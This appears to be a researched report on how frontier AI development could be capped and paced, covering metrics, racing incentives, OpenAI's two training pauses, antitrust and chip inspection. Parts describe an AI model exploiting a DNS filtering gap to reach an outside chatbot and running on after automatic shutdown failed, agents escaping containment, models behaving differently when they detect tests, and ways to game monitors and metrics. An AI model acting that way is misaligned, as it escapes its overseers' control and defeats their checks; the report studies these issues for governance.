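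### Revenue from wide use

Broad access makes a slowdown affordable because companies can keep earning money from their existing models. But they can also spend that money on more chips, which can undo the slowdown. Suppose a company uses half of its chips for capability research and a new rule cuts that share to 5%. The research loses nine-tenths of its computing power. If sales then allow the company to double its stock of chips every six months, after about 20 months 5% of the stock will equal the number of chips that research used before the rule.

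A cap on the absolute amount would not weaken in this way. The AI Futures Project would keep percentages but have the government measure capabilities and change the percentages if progress was too fast. This works only if officials act on the measurements. Under the stricter agreement, no one could legally use extra chips for large training runs. But a country with more chips could break out of the agreement faster, so Scher and colleagues would let the governing council limit how many AI chips the world makes each year.

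Customers give AI companies data as well as money. A company could train on records of what its users ask and how its models perform, or pay an outside firm to generate training data with its own public model. The AI Futures Project would forbid both practices.

### Open models outside the cap

Scher and colleagues accept that people will keep using weights they have already downloaded, but think governments could still prevent large changes to those models. Their draft leaves groups of up to 16 H100s, a common type of AI chip, outside the monitored data centres because smaller groups would be too hard to find. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. By the draft's estimate, they can perform 10²² operations in a little over a week, so they would reach the limit for retraining an existing model in about ten weeks. A determined group could therefore exceed that limit on a modest budget,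 though training a new model up to the main limit would take it two years.

People can also improve a model without retraining it, by writing better instructions or connecting many copies into a team of agents. The draft does not count methods that leave the weights unchanged as creating frontier models. This keeps ordinary use free of control, but the cap would not cover some gains in ability.

Better training methods pose a larger problem. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that now takes 10²⁴ operations would take 10²² in a little over four years, and someone with 16 chips could train it in a week without permission. They would therefore also restrict research into better methods, though they say this is normally a bad idea. felipecalerof notes that the easier it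 becomes to reach a banned level, the more countries and small groups can do so, and the more each of them would gain from breaking the rule. Without limits on research, slow development with broad access will therefore probably last some years at most. With those limits, people keep broad access to AI but lose broad access to knowledge about how to build it.

### When using a model is research

Scher and colleagues treated existing models leniently because they judged that, given the state of AI in August 2025, running those models would not obviously do much to advance superintelligence. They warned that if a model could substantially automate AI development, controlling training would no longer be enough, and governments would need more invasive controls on use.

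That condition is now much closer. By September 2026, Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development. If governments froze training today but left such models available to everyone, those models could keep advancing the frontier. A provider could refuse to help with AI research, but much of that research looks like ordinary programming, so the provider would also refuse honest customers, and anyone running an open model would avoid the refusals. Even a plan meant to keep access broad might therefore need to restrict access to the most capable existing models, and the longer governments wait to slow development, the more models that exception will cover.

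### The gap between internal and public models

A company barred from training larger models has less to hide. Under milder rules, it could keep improving a model internally while selling the public an older one.

To prevent this, the AI Futures Project suggests that companies do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. The public would then probably get a new model before the company's own researchers could use it to build the next. If the length of the tasks AI can handle doubles every 3.6 months, the newest model could handle tasks about 5.7 times as long as the model used for research could. If each doubling took twice as long, the ratio would be 2.4. The rule therefore slows research most when progress is fastest, and slows it only a little if sceptics are right that self-improvement is weak.

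But the rule does not require anyone to release a model. A company could keep one secret for nine months and then use it for research without the public knowing. The rule would need to be paired with a second one requiring companies to release new models within the nine months, or at least tell independent assessors about them. If a model has dangerous abilities in cyberattack or biology, telling assessors may be the most a company can safely do.

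*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* welcomes the aim of the group's international plan to give insiders and outsiders equally intelligent models, but objects that the plan contains no procedures for making decisions. If development were slow and access broad, somebody would have to decide when the cap rises, which uses are exempt and which models are too dangerous to spread.

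## What could a limit on AI development be measured by?

Anyone who wants to limit AI development must first choose a quantity to cap, such as the computation used in a training run, how well a model predicts text, its test scores, or the share of a company's chips used for research. Leicht argues that pacing is hard to debate because nobody knows what it would mean in practice, so opponents attack proposals nobody has made and supporters promise benefits that may never come. The debate became more concrete in late 2026, when senior scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic published internal measurements of their models and disagreed about how far a limit could rely on those measurements.

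The measure has to track the abilities people worry about, and keep tracking them once companies stand to gain or lose billions of dollars from the result.

### Training compute

Existing laws rely on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token of training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations.

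The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, known as SB 53, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ and counts later stages such as reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. Both laws impose duties above their thresholds, such as reporting serious incidents, but neither caps the size of a training run.

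Officials can use the number of chips and the planned running time to estimate a training run's compute before it starts, without looking at the model. Measures of the finished model give them less warning because they are available only after training.

But training compute is becoming a poor guide to a model's ability. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, some of these models set new performance records. A rule that applied only to individual models above 10²⁶ operations would not have covered them.

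Kaplan attributes this to better training methods. If the operations needed for a given ability fall to a third each year, an ability that took 10²⁶ operations in late 2023 takes fewer than 4 × 10²⁴ in late 2026. Legislators could lower the threshold every year, but they would have to guess the rate, and the law would gradually extend to cover universities and small start-ups.

A company can also shift computation outside the training run that counts under the law. It can have a large model write training data for a smaller one, or let the finished model run longer on each answer.

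### Pretraining loss and perplexity

Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text, whatever it cost to train. Testers take text that the model has never seen and look up the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. As Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains, they take the negative natural logarithm of each probability and average the results. For N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N,

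loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N), and perplexity = e^loss.

Suppose a passage has three tokens, to which the model gave probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The negative logarithms are about 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08. Their average, 1.39, is the loss, and the perplexity is e^1.39, or about 4. This means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

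In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues showed that a model's loss falls smoothly as developers add parameters, data and computing power. Developers can therefore use loss to forecast how strong a model will be. Loss also reflects gains in efficiency, which a count of operations does not capture.

In November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that the loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest model, which is a fall in perplexity from about 2.7 to 2.2. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) of METR, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast.

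Scores on tests of what finished models can do did not accelerate nearly as much as the fall in loss, according to Radar Digital, and researchers disagree about why. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its sample is small. A limit on the yearly fall in loss would have required a drastic slowdown in 2026, while a limit on the yearly rise in test scores would have required a much smaller one.

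### OpenAI's proposal

Pachocki (2026) published the figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on November 22 to support a proposal for common limits on AI development. Developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross them until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as a better successor to today's chain-of-thought monitoring. He thinks the progress of pretraining is key to understanding the field because he regards most AI techniques as ways of harnessing the intelligence that pretraining produces.

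Eight days later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, built on this in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose limiting how smart superintelligence may become relative to people and requiring developers to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. Altman and Brockman call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ".

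Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, is poorly suited to setting a limit relative to human ability. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people were worse at predicting the next token than even small language models of the time. By this measure, AI passed human ability years ago, when it was still far less capable than people at most work.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four difficulties that Pachocki himself acknowledges. Companies' scores are hard to compare, a score does not correspond to any particular dangerous ability, progress outside pretraining does not count, and nobody knows how low loss can go. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime advocate of halting AI development, said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale.

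In *People must remain in control of the future*, the education researcher Downes (2026) called the plan a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That criticism fits a limit that rises whenever companies are ready to go further, but it is too strong if the conditions for raising the limit are demanding and someone enforces them.

### Same loss, different abilities

Kaplan replied on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. He calls loss an "excellent research tool" but a flawed basis for a limit, mainly because it leaves out reinforcement learning. According to Radar Digital and Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), his evidence is that some models with similar losses have very different scores on Anthropic's capability index.

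| Models | Pretraining loss | Scores on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly identical | 130, 133 and 140 |
| GPT-4o and o3 | Roughly the same | 127 and 149 |
| GPT-4.5 and o3 | Better for GPT-4.5 | 137 and 149 |

The best score on Epoch AI's original index has risen by about 16.6 points a year. If Anthropic's version has a similar scale, the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 equals more than a year of progress at the frontier, with almost no change in loss between the two models. Testers ran the models in different configurations, so the scores are not perfectly comparable, but this is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

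OpenAI's history supports Kaplan. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-5.2 had only a slightly better loss than GPT-4, which was almost three years older. A cap just below GPT-4's loss would probably have blocked GPT-4.5, but it would have allowed most of what OpenAI gained from teaching its models to reason.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure how much progress would continue under a cap on loss. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and fitted an equation that predicts a model's score on Epoch's index from its loss and release date. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models overall. If the result holds for the leading companies, a cap on loss could at most halve the pace. But the share of progress that would continue is uncertain,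 ranging from 35% to 75%. The result changed little when he used web text instead of code, which weakens another of Ord's objections, that newer models look better on OpenAI's chart because they train on more code.

The actual slowdown might be less than half. Under a cap, companies would move researchers and chips into reinforcement learning, and Ivanov's data don't show what would happen if they all did so at once. Kaplan worries about that shift because reinforcement learning has its own alignment problems. According to Lorica, Pachocki expects that a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027. Larsen and colleagues think existing pretrained models may be good enough to become superhuman AI researchers through further training alone.

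### How to look worse than you are

Companies normally want good test scores, but a cap on loss would give them a reason to make a model look bad at prediction while keeping it good at everything else. This is not hard to do. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite on any text that contains a Z, yet it could be extremely capable.

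Auditors would notice that trick at once, but a much milder one still has a large effect. If a developer trains a model to give one token in every hundred a probability of one in a million instead of one-half, the model's average loss rises by about 0.13, enough to hide ten months of OpenAI's recent progress. The developer can reverse the change later if it knows which tokens it tampered with.

Perplexity also depends on how a model divides text into tokens. In the three-token example above, the model gave the whole passage a probability of 1/64. A second model that gives the passage the same probability but divides it into six tokens has a perplexity of 2 instead of 4. Testers can correct for this by averaging over characters instead of tokens, as long as everyone uses the same method.

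Larsen and colleagues propose that auditors read the training code and data, and briefly retrain a model to bring out any ability the developer had hidden. Some cases would remain unclear. For example, a company might have good technical reasons to train its model to predict several tokens at once, or to fill gaps in a passage, even though this also worsens the model's score.

A cap on loss would also let unused training methods build up, and a rival could steal them before the cap rose. Larsen and colleagues still think a cap would do more good than harm if a reasonable third party judged compliance. They would favour it much more if it also restricted research into pretraining methods.

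### Capability indices

A limit could apply directly to what finished models can do. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the index combines benchmarks through item response theory, a statistical method that examiners use to compare candidates who sat different papers. In its standard form, the chance that a model with ability C solves a task of difficulty D is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

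where a describes how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. If a(C − D) is 2, it succeeds 88% of the time. The method estimates abilities and difficulties together from all the available results, so a model need not take every test.

An index based on test scores includes gains from reinforcement learning, which loss omits. But testers can calculate it only after a model has been trained, and by then the developer may already have crossed the limit. They can test unfinished versions during training, though a late stage may raise the score quickly.

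Tests that can show an upper limit on a model's abilities are also running out. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* points out that companies justify releasing a model partly by showing that its abilities stay below some level. When a model solves nearly every task in a test, the result shows only that its abilities are at least that high. The article suggests testing models on unsolved problems. That would show whether they can do something new, but nobody knows how difficult an unsolved problem is until someone solves it, so these problems are hard to place on a scale of difficulty.

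A limit on how fast the index may rise would face another problem. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of short posts, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist responded to METR's report on Anthropic and broke this trend down by company. OpenAI's progress became about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Anthropic might therefore have sped up because it adopted the reinforcement learning that OpenAI was already using, and this might have had little to do with AI doing research. If so, a limit on the yearly rise would have penalised one company for catching up with another.

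A developer could also depress its score by giving the model poor tools or too little time during the test.

### Tests of whether people can still monitor a model

Altman and Brockman want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Anthropic's approach is similar. According to Radar Digital, the company would combine tests of finished models, tests of their ability to escape monitoring, and a measure of how much AI takes part in developing new systems.

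Testers can give a model an ordinary task along with a secret second one, such as copying a password, and count how often a monitor catches the second task by reading the model's reasoning and actions. If the monitor catches all of 300 attempts, testers can be 95% confident only that it misses fewer than about one in a hundred. To show that it misses fewer than one in a thousand, they would need about 3,000 attempts without a miss.

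Those figures apply to real attempts only if the planted ones resemble them. A model may behave differently when it detects a test, and a company can tune its monitor to the kinds of attempt it expects testers to plant.

Of all the candidates, monitoring tests come closest to addressing the worry that models may advance faster than humans can oversee them. But a company that passed every test could go as fast as it liked, while one that failed would have to stop or slow down. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that such conditional schemes still need some limit on research inputs that applies while a company is failing. Monitoring tests can therefore determine when a limit applies, but some other quantity has to define it.

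### Compute spent on making models more capable

Larsen and Dean propose a cap on the share of a company's computing power that goes into making models more capable. The cap covers pretraining, reinforcement learning and the experiments behind both, so a company cannot avoid it by shifting computing power from one to another. But someone has to decide which work counts as making models more capable.

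*How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) sets three requirements for a definition. Restricting the activities it covers should substantially slow AI progress. The restriction should still do so if companies rearrange or relabel their work to avoid it. Reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to classify a given activity, even where they disagree about how much it contributes to progress.

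Counting everything an AI company does would meet all three. Westover and Sheffield reject that because they want companies to be able to use their remaining chips for safety research, and because serving outside customers spreads power and knowledge of what models can do. They therefore exempt use by outside customers, along with narrowly defined safety work and product development. They would consider dropping the safety exemption, the product exemption, or both if these proved too hard to judge. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up AI, but they ignore activities that need little computing power.

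Larsen and Dean apply a similarly broad rule, which counts any computing with a positive effect on capabilities:

- training more capable models;
- experiments to improve algorithms and data;
- generating or filtering training data;
- the company's own use of AI models for any of this work.

Customer use counts too if the company trains on the results. In one invented example, a company without a cap uses 66% of its computing power for capabilities and 19% for serving customers. With a cap, those shares become 20% and 51%.

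Safety research often makes models more useful as well, so even an honest company would find it hard to choose which research a limit should count. Training models on human ratings, for instance, made them less harmful and much better at following instructions. A broad rule that counts all such work would discourage some valuable safety research, while a narrower one would give companies a reason to describe ordinary research as safety research.

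Larsen and Dean would make it riskier for companies to pass off capabilities work as harmless by having them publish descriptions of about 30 supposedly harmless projects, drawn at random in proportion to their computing power. If a tenth of that computing power went to capabilities work, the sample would have a 96% chance of including at least one capabilities project. Someone would still have to recognise it from the company's description. A company could also do the work on rented chips that it did not report.

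### Amodei's speed limit

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) lists five principles for legislation. One is "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", which it lists separately from pacing the frontier in general.

The most concrete restriction he has suggested is the waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a much more capable model to improve future ones. This limit is measured in time. The developer could still train the model, and researchers could keep using the previous one during the wait. If each model helped build a much more capable successor, a 90-day wait would allow at most four successive models a year, and a 60-day wait at most six, however fast the models worked.

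A waiting period is easy to state, but it depends on another measure of which models are "much more capable". A company might make a series of small improvements, none of which triggered a wait. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) describes a version that would prevent this, in which a company may do AI research only with models no more capable than those it had trained a set number of months earlier. It also describes a freeze, which bars companies from using any model above a fixed level of ability for AI research.

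They consider caps on computing power about as good as these rules, or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two. A cap slows research immediately, while a lag or freeze has larger effects in the long run.

### The candidates compared

| Measure | When it is available | What it misses | A way to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Better training methods | Move work outside the counted run |
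| Pretraining loss | During pretraining | Reinforcement learning | Make the model predict the test text badly |
| Capability index | After training, or on unfinished versions | Abilities without good tests | Test the model with poor tools |
| Monitoring tests | After training, or on unfinished versions | How fast capabilities rise | Tune the monitor to the expected tests |
| Share of compute for capabilities | Throughout development | Cheap ideas, growth in total chips | Relabel research |
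| Waiting period | Once a new model exists | Research with older models | Improve in many small steps |

The share of compute looks like the best single basis for a cap because it restrains all the main kinds of capability research, but it also depends more on judgement than the other measures do. Loss and index scores are more useful for checking whether a cap is working. If both keep improving at the old rate after companies report large cuts in capabilities research, either the cuts are not real or researchers have found a way to make the same progress with fewer resources. Lorica argues that AI's share of development work and people's ability to monitor it deserve at least as much attention as model performance.

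### What OpenAI leaves open

Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman do not specify where the first limit should be set, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that exceeded it. All three omissions affect whether perplexity could work as a limit.

Larsen and colleagues examine a simple first limit: for at least the next few months, companies would not train any model with a lower perplexity than current models. This avoids predicting which abilities appear at which score. But OpenAI's chart includes an internal model that is ahead of everything the company has released. If the limit were the best score any company had reached, the others could keep training better models until they caught up. If each company had to stop at its own best score, the leader would keep its lead, and the others would have less reason to agree.

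The checker would need to test every company's model on the same text and keep that text secret, since a company that knew the text could train its model to do badly on it. Companies that test their own models on their own data, as OpenAI and Anthropic do now, can show whether they are speeding up but not which of them is ahead.

The penalty would have to outweigh what a company could gain by training past the limit. Altman and Brockman write that OpenAI's pause in September came "at a real competitive cost", and a company that ignored a shared limit could gain from the same kind of delay among its rivals.

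## Can one company or country slow down if its rivals do not?

OpenAI halted much of its most advanced training twice between July and October 2026, without any agreement that its rivals would do the same. A company can therefore slow down alone for a few weeks. Slowing down for months or years is harder because rivals use the time to catch up or pull ahead. A simple game shows how strong the pressure to keep going is.

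### Why both sides race

Suppose two developers, A and B, must each decide whether to slow down or race. The table scores how good each outcome is for each developer, with A's score first.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B slows, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing. Racing is better for A in either case, and the same is true for B. Both therefore race and get 2, although both would get 3 if they slowed down together. This is the prisoner's dilemma, a term Axios applied to the American labs in its report on the July employee statement.

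A promise to slow down changes nothing by itself, since each developer still gains a point by breaking it. Suppose inspectors catch a developer that cheats with probability q and impose a penalty F. Racing against a slow rival is then worth 4 − qF on average, while slowing is worth 3, so the agreement is stable when qF is at least 1. If inspectors catch half of all violations, the penalty must be at least twice the gain from cheating, and if they catch one in ten, it must be at least ten times the gain. A company that expects to own the most valuable technology in history may not be deterred by any fine, so the penalty might have to include losing its chips.

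Developers also deal with each other repeatedly, which gives them another way to punish cheating. Suppose each resumes racing for good once it discovers that the other has cheated. The cheat gains a point every month until it is discovered and loses a point every month afterwards. If there is a 10% chance each month that somebody wins and the race ends, cheating is worthwhile only if it stays hidden for at least seven months. If the chance is 20%, four months is enough. Faster AI progress raises this chance, so inspectors have less time to find a violation.

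### When racing endangers the racer

The scores above leave out any danger from the technology itself. Suppose a catastrophe would take 20 points from each side, and its probability is 10% if one side races and 12% if both do. Subtracting the expected losses from the scores gives a different game.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | −1, 2 |
| A races | 2, −1 | −0.4, −0.4 |

Neither side now wants to race against a slow rival. But if B races, A still does better by racing, because B's racing already exposes A to most of the danger and slowing down would also leave A behind. A should slow down if it thinks there is at least a 37.5% chance that B will slow down too. If a second racer raised the risk above 15%, slowing down would be the better choice whatever the other side did.

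Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that a race between the United States and China to superintelligence is a problem of trust like this one, not a prisoner's dilemma. They argue that the assumptions that make winning seem decisive also make the race extremely dangerous.

However, both sides have to believe in the danger. If B puts the risk from a single racer at 1%, it will race whatever A does, and A then does better by racing too. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that Donald Trump thinks fears about AI are overblown, which is close to B's position. Evidence about how dangerous advanced models are may therefore help an agreement as much as inspectors would.

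The best-known formal model of an AI race is *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Teams of different ability choose how much care to take, and care slows them down. The winner's level of care is the probability of avoiding a disaster. When two teams know each other's abilities, the leader chooses a level of care equal to its lead in ability divided by the enmity between them. An enmity of 1 means that losing to the rival is as bad as a disaster. With a lead of 0.3, measured in the same units as care, and an enmity of 1, the chance of avoiding disaster is 30%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the chance rises to 60%.

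In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of an AI race, adding teams can increase the danger. Giving teams more information about everyone's abilities can also increase it, because teams that know they are close cut back on safety. Inspectors therefore have reason to report whether a company kept to a limit without revealing how good its models are. The finding is not an argument against inspections themselves, because teams in the model cannot make agreements.

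*To Regulate or Not*, by The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira and colleagues (2020), found that when a team can win the race soon, teams that ignore safety tend to win at society's expense. When winning would take longer, rules against risk-taking would leave society worse off under some conditions.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI's first pause followed the attack on Hugging Face. Kahn (2026) dates the pause to late July in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. OpenAI described it on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks, the company stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. It also stopped research jobs in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed the jobs one by one. Many of these jobs had not restarted by August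 18, and OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold. OpenAI stressed in *Pacing our model development* that other research, training and products continued.

The second pause began with a model that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web. On September 20, the model found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates web addresses into numbers, and used the gap to send questions to a public chatbot. A monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand.

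OpenAI abandoned that run and later extended the halt to all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models, as IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports. The halt was broader than the summer's but had ended by October 1. While it was in effect, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it.

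OpenAI says the summer's security work caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and that monitoring now takes computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use. It has not quantified the effect of either pause. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a rival that kept working would have extended its models' time horizon by about 9% in two weeks, and by about 17% over both pauses. Those figures overstate OpenAI's loss, because much of its research continued.

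The first pause seems to have done OpenAI little commercial damage. By September 11, the company had released GPT-6 Astra, and demand was so high that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan (Siddiqui, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, 2026). Pausing may also have helped OpenAI keep staff. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without the pause (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026).

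OpenAI has since improved its ability to stop AI work. On November 9 it introduced Control Room, which tracks and halts such work, according to its *Safety* news page. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that a central system can now stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. That would have helped in September, when people knew about the problem for more than two hours before the model stopped, but not in July, when nobody at the company knew what the agents were doing.

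Both pauses followed failures of containment and ended once OpenAI judged that it had fixed the immediate problems. They are good evidence that a leading company can stop to fix such problems, but much weaker evidence that it could wait a year for alignment research to catch up.

### Does a lone pause only change who leads?

Anthropic has argued that if one developer stops, the others will continue, and the most advanced models will then come from a company that may be less careful. Amodei applies similar reasoning to countries, writing that declining to build AI "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers" or deprives people of its benefits.

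A pause can end before the leader loses its place, though. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, a leader can use its lead to work on safety and still win. Amodei writes in the second part of his essay that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission, so even he thinks a leader can sometimes accept delay.

How long a company or country can pause depends on its lead over its rivals, which is far longer between countries than between companies. A month after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, OpenAI nearly matched its hacking ability. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. An American company can therefore pause for weeks, perhaps a month or two, without falling behind, and the American government could pause all its companies at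 once for several months. After a pause has used up the lead, neither could pause again without falling behind.

A lone pause could achieve more if rivals imitated it. Amodei calls this a "race to the top", and says that other companies have become interested in Anthropic's practices when job candidates gave those practices as a reason for choosing Anthropic. Rivals did not immediately imitate OpenAI's first pause. According to Axios, Anthropic had said four days before OpenAI's announcement that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. A month later Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down, but he did not give OpenAI's example as a reason.

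### The antitrust obstacle

An agreement among companies could last longer than one company's pause, but it may be illegal. On September 18, 2026, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow development, mainly on September 12, when Amodei published his essay and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly agreed with it. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs want to represent all such subscribers in the country. They do not object to a company deciding on its own to slow down.

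American courts usually treat an agreement between competitors to limit output as illegal without weighing its benefits, and safety is a poor defence. In 1978 an engineers' association that barred its members from bidding against each other on price argued before the Supreme Court that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The court refused to accept that competition itself could be the problem.

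The plaintiffs will still have to prove an agreement. Four executives can praise the same idea on the same day without having agreed to anything, and the law generally protects companies that jointly ask the government to act, as in the July statement. A shared testing standard, which each company could meet in its own time, would also be easier to defend than a shared limit on how fast they develop AI. But even a weak lawsuit can make lawyers reluctant to let rivals discuss their training schedules.

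Amodei anticipated the problem and wrote that it would help if the government mediated talks between the labs "or at least enable[d]" them. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance that it does not intend to challenge a plan, but this does not stop private lawsuits. The Defense Production Act offers more protection, because companies that follow a voluntary agreement approved under it have a defence against antitrust claims. The government used it in 2020 to let competing suppliers coordinate the distribution of medical equipment. Either course requires an administration that wants the labs to slow down.

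### Evaluators inside the companies

Companies also need a way to tell whether their rivals are keeping an agreement. Amodei considers embedded evaluators the key to this. In September he committed Anthropic to hosting evaluators who would check that the company followed its safety practices and promises, and help assess the alignment of models during and after training. Evaluators had started work there by November. Amodei wants governments to require every frontier developer to host them.

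His precedent is banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. American regulators keep permanent teams of examiners at the largest banks, with mixed results. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on a set of trades even though dozens of federal examiners worked at the bank. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that its supervisors had seen serious weaknesses but had not acted forcefully enough. Working on site gives examiners access to information, but they still have to find what is relevant and be willing to act on it.

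Bank examiners at least work for the state, and a bank cannot send them away, whereas Anthropic's evaluators are there at Anthropic's invitation. Experience with outside reviewers so far comes mostly from METR's temporary assignments, in which the companies decided what METR could examine or publish. Such a review will not reassure a rival much unless the evaluator can report a broken promise without the company's permission.

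With that right, embedded evaluators could confirm that a company had kept to its limit on capability research without revealing its plans to competitors, which other methods cannot do. Using them would protect trade secrets and avoid some of the exchanges between rivals that worry antitrust lawyers. This would be much harder to arrange between countries, since neither the United States nor China is likely to let the other's evaluators work inside its most advanced laboratories.

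### Counting chips

The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues relies on counting equipment, which governments can do without trusting each other. The United States and China would lead a coalition of countries as the first members of its executive council, and each could use its own intelligence services to check on the other.

The coalition would have to do three things:

- find existing AI chips, using sales records, mandatory reports, electricity use, intelligence work, whistleblowers and inspections at short notice;
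- follow new chips from the factory, which is feasible because few companies can make them;
- monitor how data centres use their chips, with inspectors on site at first and later with tamper-resistant devices built into the chips.

Large data centres are easy to find. A hundred thousand H100 chips with their cooling and networks use roughly 150 megawatts, about as much as a small city. But a training run at the draft's upper limit of 10²⁴ operations needs only about 1,000 H100s for 12 days. At 2025 prices those chips cost around $31 million, and they use about as much power as a large office building. Satellite images would not reveal them, so the coalition would depend on accurate records of who bought each chip.

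Inspections would need to be frequent or the penalties severe. Suppose inspectors visit a randomly chosen tenth of all suspicious sites every three months. They would have about a 34% chance of visiting a particular hidden site within a year. By the earlier condition, the penalty would have to be almost three times what the cheat stood to gain, even if the inspectors recognised every violation they saw.

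Arms control shows that enemies can check each other's compliance by counting weapons. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles, and each stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories. The treaty outlasted the Soviet Union but ended in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of deploying a banned missile.

### What inspectors cannot yet see

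Nobody has a reliable way to verify that a country has stopped looking for better training methods. A new method may be a few pages of mathematics or a small change to a program. Scher and colleagues propose legal bans on some research, backed by several kinds of checking, and cite restrictions on nuclear and chemical weapons research as precedents. Those fields need unusual materials that inspectors can look for. AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, but a small experiment can run on hardware that their proposal leaves unmonitored.

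Secret research would matter more each year. If training methods become three times as efficient annually, a country that secretly continued its research for two years could match, in a legal training run, what an honest country would need nine times as much computing power to achieve.

Inspectors would also struggle to tell what a monitored data centre is doing. The draft begins by distinguishing chips that train new models from chips that run existing ones. But in reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time attempting tasks, which looks a lot like ordinary use. A model doing AI research also looks much like one writing ordinary software. To tell these uses apart, an inspector would probably need to see the work itself, including a company's secrets or its customers' data.

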